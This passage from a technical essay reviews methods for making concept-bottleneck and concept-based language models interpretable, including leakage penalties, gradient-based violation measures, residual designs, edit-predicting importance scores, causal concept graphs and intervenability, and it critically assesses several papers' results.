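The two-concept model from the last section already has the structure that many designers of interpretable models want. Each stored number holds only one concept, and the model computes its answer from those numbers alone. A has no influence on the answer, but it still has 0.53 bits of mutual information with the answer because A and B usually agree in the data. Changing how a model stores its concepts can't remove a correlation between those concepts in the data.

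Designers can still remove other sources of disagreement, such as leakage into a concept's slot or information that reaches the output without passing through any concept. They can also give each concept an importance score that, unlike mutual information, predicts the effect of an edit.

### Limiting what a learned concept may carry

The usual concept loss checks only whether one can read the concept from its slot. As Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out, a slot that encoded the entire photograph would pass. For the slot Zⱼ to encode only its own concept Cⱼ, it must also satisfy

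$$I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)=0$$

so that once we know whether the bird has black wings, the photograph X gives no further information about the number in the "black wings" slot.

Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model adds a penalty for violating this condition. During training, the network computes a value fⱼ(x) for each slot and adds random noise with a variance of 1. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting distribution and a target distribution that depends only on the true concept. For a binary concept, the target has the same variance and a mean tⱼ of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The divergence is then half the squared distance between the means, so the whole loss is

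$$L_Y+\beta\sum_j L_{C_j}+\gamma\sum_j \tfrac12\big(f_j(x)-t_j\big)^2$$

In the earlier example of leakage, the first slot held 0.1 or 0.4 when the first concept was absent, depending on whether the second was present. The penalty would pull both values towards −3. The noise would hide most of any small remaining difference, since two equally common values 0.1 apart convey only about 0.002 bits. We also know how to correct a concept, by setting its slot to 3 or −3, the values that training aimed for.

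To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues took properties that weren't on the concept list and trained classifiers to predict each one, first from the true concepts and then from the true concepts and the slots together. Their score is the share of the property's entropy that the slots remove. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with a minimal one that has the strongest penalty they tried:

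| Dataset | Concept accuracy (ordinary) | Leakage (ordinary) | Leakage (minimal) | Task accuracy (ordinary) | Task accuracy (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 100% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 100% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 98.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |
| CUB (birds) | 96.3% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
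| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 84.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |

The penalty lowered concept accuracy by at most half a point. The large drops in task accuracy on the first two datasets show how much the ordinary bottleneck had relied on leakage. In both, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts such as colour and size, which reveal little about shape. The ordinary model was nearly always right, so it must have stored the shape in slots named after other properties.

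The leakage score missed some of this because it covered only the colours of the floor and wall. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, the score was only 2.5%, but the model still identified every shape correctly. Two other designs, which place a stricter bottleneck after the slots, identified only 29.7% of shapes correctly. The slots of the weakly penalised model must therefore still have contained information about shape.

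On the photographs, a good deal of leakage survived even the strongest penalty. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that removing all of it depends on the capacity of the network. But the penalty itself may allow some leakage. If a photograph hides a bird's wings, the network can't be sure of the true concept, and the value with the lowest expected penalty is 3(2p − 1), where p is the probability that the concept is present. For p = 0.7 this is 1.2. The value depends on whatever else in the photograph made black wings likely, so it can still hint at the species. The results fit this explanation. The penalty removed all the measured leakage where concept accuracy was 100%, half of it at 98%, about a third at 96% and a twentieth at 85%. (For the birds and animals, however, the reductions are not much larger than the margins of error.)

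Almudévar and colleagues then corrected concepts to their true values and measured the error. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased the ordinary bottleneck's error. Minimal models with a weak or moderate penalty generally improved the most, except on the animal data, where all the methods did about equally well. These tests measure how much the corrections help, but not how far each concept moves the output. With the penalty, editing a slot changes only one concept, but the classifier may still not use that slot, just as the two-concept model doesn't use A.

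### Penalising all information about the input

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, use a broader penalty. They penalise I(X; Ĉ), which is everything that the learned concepts Ĉ reveal about the input. Because the network computes Ĉ from X, this splits into two parts:

$$I(X;\hat C)=I(C;\hat C)+I(X;\hat C\mid C)$$

The first part is the information about the true concepts that the slots are supposed to hold, and the second is leakage. The penalty therefore also discourages learning the concepts, and the other terms in the loss have to offset this. The minimal model's penalty targets only the leakage, one slot at a time.

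The broader penalty can be added to many kinds of bottleneck without changing their structure or collecting more labels. Galliamov and colleagues tested two versions on seven kinds of model. One replaces the information terms with cross-entropies, and the other estimates I(X; Ĉ) directly. On the bird photographs, task accuracy rose in all 14 comparisons, for example from 70.8% to 72.7% in a soft joint model. On the animal data, task accuracy rose in six comparisons, fell in seven and stayed the same in one, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong. Concept accuracy on the animal data fell in 12 of the 14 comparisons, by up to 1.3 points.

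Galliamov and colleagues argue that the penalty can raise accuracy, even though it removes information, because it helps a model generalise to new data. Their largest gain on the birds, from 64.4% to 69.1%, supports this. It came from hard models with independent training, which have very little leakage to remove, so better generalisation probably explains it. Higher accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the penalty has removed unwanted information from the concepts. Galliamov and colleagues also report less leakage and stronger effects from corrections, which is more relevant evidence.

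### Making the output a function of the concepts alone

Even if every slot is clean, the output may depend on information that isn't in any slot. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general theory of interpretable models, and one of its requirements is that the output can change only if a concept changes.

They test this with gradients. At a given input or internal state z, the gradient of a concept is the direction in which a small change to z raises that concept fastest, and the output has gradients too. If the output depends on z only through the concepts, then by the chain rule its gradients are combinations of the concepts' gradients. Let the columns of Q_c be perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept gradients, and let Q_f do the same for the output gradients. The violation is

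$$1-\frac{\lVert Q_c^{\top}Q_f\rVert_F^2}{\text{rank}(\nabla_z f)}$$

where the numerator adds up the squared entries of the matrix and the rank is the number of columns of Q_f. The result is 0 if the output gradients lie entirely within the span of the concept gradients, and 1 if they are perpendicular to it.

Suppose that z has three coordinates and the two concepts are simply z₁ and z₂. The measure then gives these results at z = (0, 0, 0):

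| Output | Violation | What edits would show |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₃ | 0.5 | z₃ affects the output but isn't a concept |
| z₂ | 0 | The first concept has no effect |
| 0.001 z₁ | 0 | The first concept has almost no effect, and the second has none |
| z₁ + max(0, z₃ − 5) | 0 | A large increase in z₃ affects the output |

The second and third rows show that a score of 0 doesn't imply that any particular concept has a large effect, because the measure compares directions and ignores the size of the gradients. The last row shows that the measure is local. It describes tiny changes around one input, and the output may respond to something else further away.

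Barbiero and colleagues trained a small network with a penalty on the violation at a single input. After about 1,000 passes through the data, the violation at that input was as low as in a network built to compute its output from the concept. At other inputs, the output still varied in directions that left the concept unchanged. Only building the network to compute its output from the concept guarantees a violation of 0 at every input.

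Barbiero and colleagues also applied the measure to Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. Before it predicts a token, Steerling builds a hidden state from about 33,000 labeled, supervised concepts and 101,000 unsupervised ones learned during training. The researchers kept the K most active supervised concepts and measured how much of the hidden state's gradient lay outside their span. The violation fell below 0.1 at about K = 500, roughly 1.5% of the supervised concepts. They conclude that the model's predictions depend almost entirely on these concepts.

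That conclusion goes further than the calculation supports. The calculation left out the unsupervised concepts, so it measures how concentrated the supervised part is, but not how much of a prediction comes from that part. It also doesn't show that each of the 500 concepts matters. To find out what "election law" contributes to the next word, we would still have to change its activation and look at the output. And 500 concepts are too many for a person to check. When Barbiero and colleagues masked all but the 16 most active concepts, the violation disappeared, but the model's predictions became worse.

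For comparison, they measured whether the gradients of Qwen2.5's predictions lay in the span of the gradients of its written reasoning. The violation was above 0.8, which they take as evidence that the reasoning doesn't explain the prediction. Editing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes would test this directly, since a large edit could change the answer even when the local gradients point in different directions.

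### What a residual does to influence

Barbiero and colleagues did test influence directly in small language models, which had between 4 and 10 million parameters. They trained them on simple stories with 623 automatically extracted concepts. The models differed in what they did with the residual, meaning the information that the concepts don't capture:

- **No residual.** The model predicted tokens from the concepts alone. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was more than ten times that of an ordinary language model.
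- **Unconstrained residual.** This closed most of the gap in perplexity, but the average effect of changing a concept fell to about a third of its size in the model without a residual.
- **Isolated residual.** The concept part trained on its own loss, and the residual learned to supply what that part couldn't predict. This model had the lowest perplexity of the four, and changing a concept had about twice as much effect as with an unconstrained residual.
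- **A small version of Steerling.** It had the weakest average effect. But its test injected concept vectors into early layers, whereas the other tests overwrote concept activations, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

They also set whole groups of related concepts to 0 or 1 and measured the total probability of the words associated with each group. Setting a group to 1 rather than 0 more than doubled this probability in the model without a residual and in the one with an isolated residual. The increase was smaller in the model with an unconstrained residual.

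With the isolated residual, changing a concept had the same average effect whether the residual was on or off. Barbiero and colleagues call this property consistency. In terms of logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, it requires that

$$f(c',z)-f(c,z)=F(c')-F(c)$$

where F is the concept part alone, f is the full model, and c′ is the edited list of concepts.

Consistency doesn't guarantee that an edit will change the answer. Suppose a bird classifier gives "cardinal" 2 points for a crest, and the residual adds another 5 because it also encodes the crest and the red feathers. If we overwrite "crest" with "absent", the score drops by 2 points with or without the residual. But the residual still adds its 5 points, so the answer may remain "cardinal". Editing the crest out of the photograph would change both the concept and the residual, and could have a larger effect.

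Barbiero and colleagues show that a residual recovers most of the performance lost by restricting a model to concepts, and that careful training preserves much of the concepts' influence. But the full model's output is then no longer a function of the concepts alone, so these results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design.

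### Importance scores that predict the effect of an edit

Another approach is to require that a concept's stated importance tell us what will happen if we change it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the paper that introduces Steerling-8B, call this requirement agreement. Let Δ̂ℓ be the change in a token's logit that the importance scores predict, and let Δℓ be the change after somebody makes the edit and reruns the model. Agreement requires that

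$$\lvert\Delta\ell-\hat\Delta\ell\rvert\le\xi$$

for every edit in a stated family, where ξ is the tolerance. Mutual information could not meet this requirement in the two-concept model, since the 0.53 bits for A would have to predict an effect of zero. A probe also fails a companion requirement, that the variable must be part of the computation that produces the output.

Steerling meets the agreement condition exactly for one kind of edit. It writes its final hidden state as a sum:

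$$\bar h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon$$

Here kᵢ and uⱼ are the activations of the supervised and unsupervised concepts, Kᵢ and Uⱼ are their vectors, and ε is the residual. The last step is linear, so supervised concept i contributes kᵢKᵢᵀW_y to the logit of token y, where W_y is that token's weight vector. If kᵢ is 0.6 and KᵢᵀW_y is 2, the contribution is 1.2, and setting kᵢ to 0 lowers the logit by exactly 1.2.

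This is true by algebra as long as we hold the residual, ε, fixed. Madsen and colleagues define ε as the original hidden state minus the two sums, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. If we changed kᵢ and then recalculated ε, the new ε would cancel the edit and the output would stay the same. Training randomly drops parts of the residual to discourage the model from relying on it.

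Even when dependence and influence agree, a variable can carry information that its name doesn't describe, which is called leakage. Madsen and colleagues explain that a "sports" variable might contain hidden information about gender. Its importance score could still correctly predict the effect of editing the variable, even though "sports" would only partly describe what it contains. They therefore also require that the names describe the variables accurately and that the named variables account for enough of the prediction. To limit leakage, training sometimes replaces the predicted concepts with the labelled ones.

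None of the four interpretability metrics tracked for Steerling compares predicted with observed changes. One measures how well the model detects labelled concepts, and another measures how independently its supervised and unsupervised parts vary. A third uses a language model to judge whether the tokens a concept promotes fit its name, and Steerling scored 3.77 out of 5. The fourth is the share of the logit's total size that comes from concepts rather than the residual, and Steerling's share was 87.6%.

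That share also counts unsupervised concepts, and it sums the absolute values of contributions. If the supervised concepts contributed +10 to a logit, the unsupervised ones −10 and the residual +1, the share would be 95%, but the logit would be 1, the same as the residual's contribution. So the 87.6% doesn't mean that named concepts determine 87.6% of each prediction.

Madsen and colleagues did test influence directly by steering the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts. They added a concept's vector to the hidden state at several layers, had the model write 128 tokens, and used a language model to score the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. These were the average scores after the main stage of training:

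| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering made the concept appear more strongly than prompting did, but it damaged the text. About a third of the concepts never became active in the bottleneck, however strong the steering was. The agreement formula doesn't cover this kind of edit, because the added vector passes through further nonlinear layers before it reaches the final sum. Madsen and colleagues attribute the weak response to the lack of such edits in training, and added a steering phase to the next stage.

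The concept module adds about 4% to Steerling's parameters. After further training on mathematics and code, the model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Labeling the text with concepts takes more work. Madsen and colleagues built an automatic system that labeled about 1.5 trillion tokens. In a blind test, people rated how well concept names fitted the evidence. The system's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

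### Letting a change spread to other concepts

So far, changing one concept has left the others unchanged. But if a radiologist corrects "bone spurs", the model's estimate of a related concept may also need to change. In 2024, Singhi, Kim and colleagues proposed concept realignment, in which a trained module updates the remaining concept values after a correction, using relationships between concepts learned from data. The original bottleneck model needs no changes. Singhi and colleagues found that with realignment, people had to make fewer corrections to reach a given accuracy.

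Other designs arrange the concepts in a causal graph, so that changing one concept affects only those downstream of it. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues introduced causal concept graph models in 2024 to make the structure of a model's own reasoning visible. The causally reliable bottleneck models of De Felice and colleagues (2025) are meant to match real-world causes, and learn the graph from data and background knowledge such as scientific literature. Both groups tested interventions and reported accuracy similar to that of ordinary models.

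Realignment and causal graphs can give different results for the same edit. Suppose a detector for the two-concept model is completely unsure about A and B, and somebody then sets A to "present":

| How A and B are related in the world | Probability of B after realignment | Probability of B in a causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 90% | 90% |
| B causes A | 90% | 50% |
| They share a cause | 90% | 50% |

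If the person is correcting a mistake, realignment is right in every row, because the correction is evidence about this image and B is present in 90% of the images that contain A. A causal graph that treated the correction as an intervention would give the wrong answer in the last two rows. If the person is instead asking what would happen if somebody added A to the scene, the causal graph is right, because adding an effect doesn't bring about its cause.

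The causal graph also shows when dependence and influence can agree. If A causes B and nothing else links them, the effect of a spreading edit is 0.8, the same as the difference in average score between inputs with and without A. In the other two cases, that difference is still 0.8, but the effect is 0.

This agreement is only as reliable as the graph. We can't determine which of A and B causes the other from observations of them alone, so the direction has to come from experiments, background knowledge or further assumptions. If the arrow points the wrong way, the model will still compute the effect of an edit exactly under its graph, but the graph won't match the real causes.

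### Training an existing model to respond

All these designs change how somebody builds a model. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, start instead with an ordinary trained network and a small set of examples with concept labels. They train a probe q to read the concepts from the activations z. To set the concepts to new values c′, they look for activations that satisfy the probe without moving far from the original ones:

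$$z'=\arg\min_{\tilde z}\ \lambda\,L_C\big(q(\tilde z),c'\big)+d(z,\tilde z)$$

where d measures distance and λ controls how closely the probe's reading must match c′. The rest of the network, g, then computes its answer from z′. Laguna and colleagues define intervenability as the average reduction in the error of the answer:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(g(z),y)-L_Y(g(z'),y)\big]$$

Intervenability can be low even if the probe is accurate, so Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned the network to give the right answer from the edited activations. They found that fine-tuning made corrections more effective and often improved the calibration of the predicted probabilities. On chest X-rays, the fine-tuned networks responded better to corrections than concept bottleneck models did. The method needs far fewer concept labels than training a bottleneck from scratch.

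Intervenability measures gain, so like other tests of correction, it can understate the concepts' influence in an accurate network. The search for z′ checks only the concepts that the probe reads, so the score could also be positive because the edit changed a correlated concept.

Fine-tuning also changes the network we wanted to explain. Suppose the stored A in the two-concept model is always right but the stored B is sometimes wrong. The original network doesn't use A. Training it to answer correctly after people have corrected A would teach it to use A as evidence about B, which would make its answers more accurate. A would then both influence and predict the output. That is useful to someone who wants to correct the network, but we can't learn why the original network made a particular decision by intervening on the fine-tuned version.
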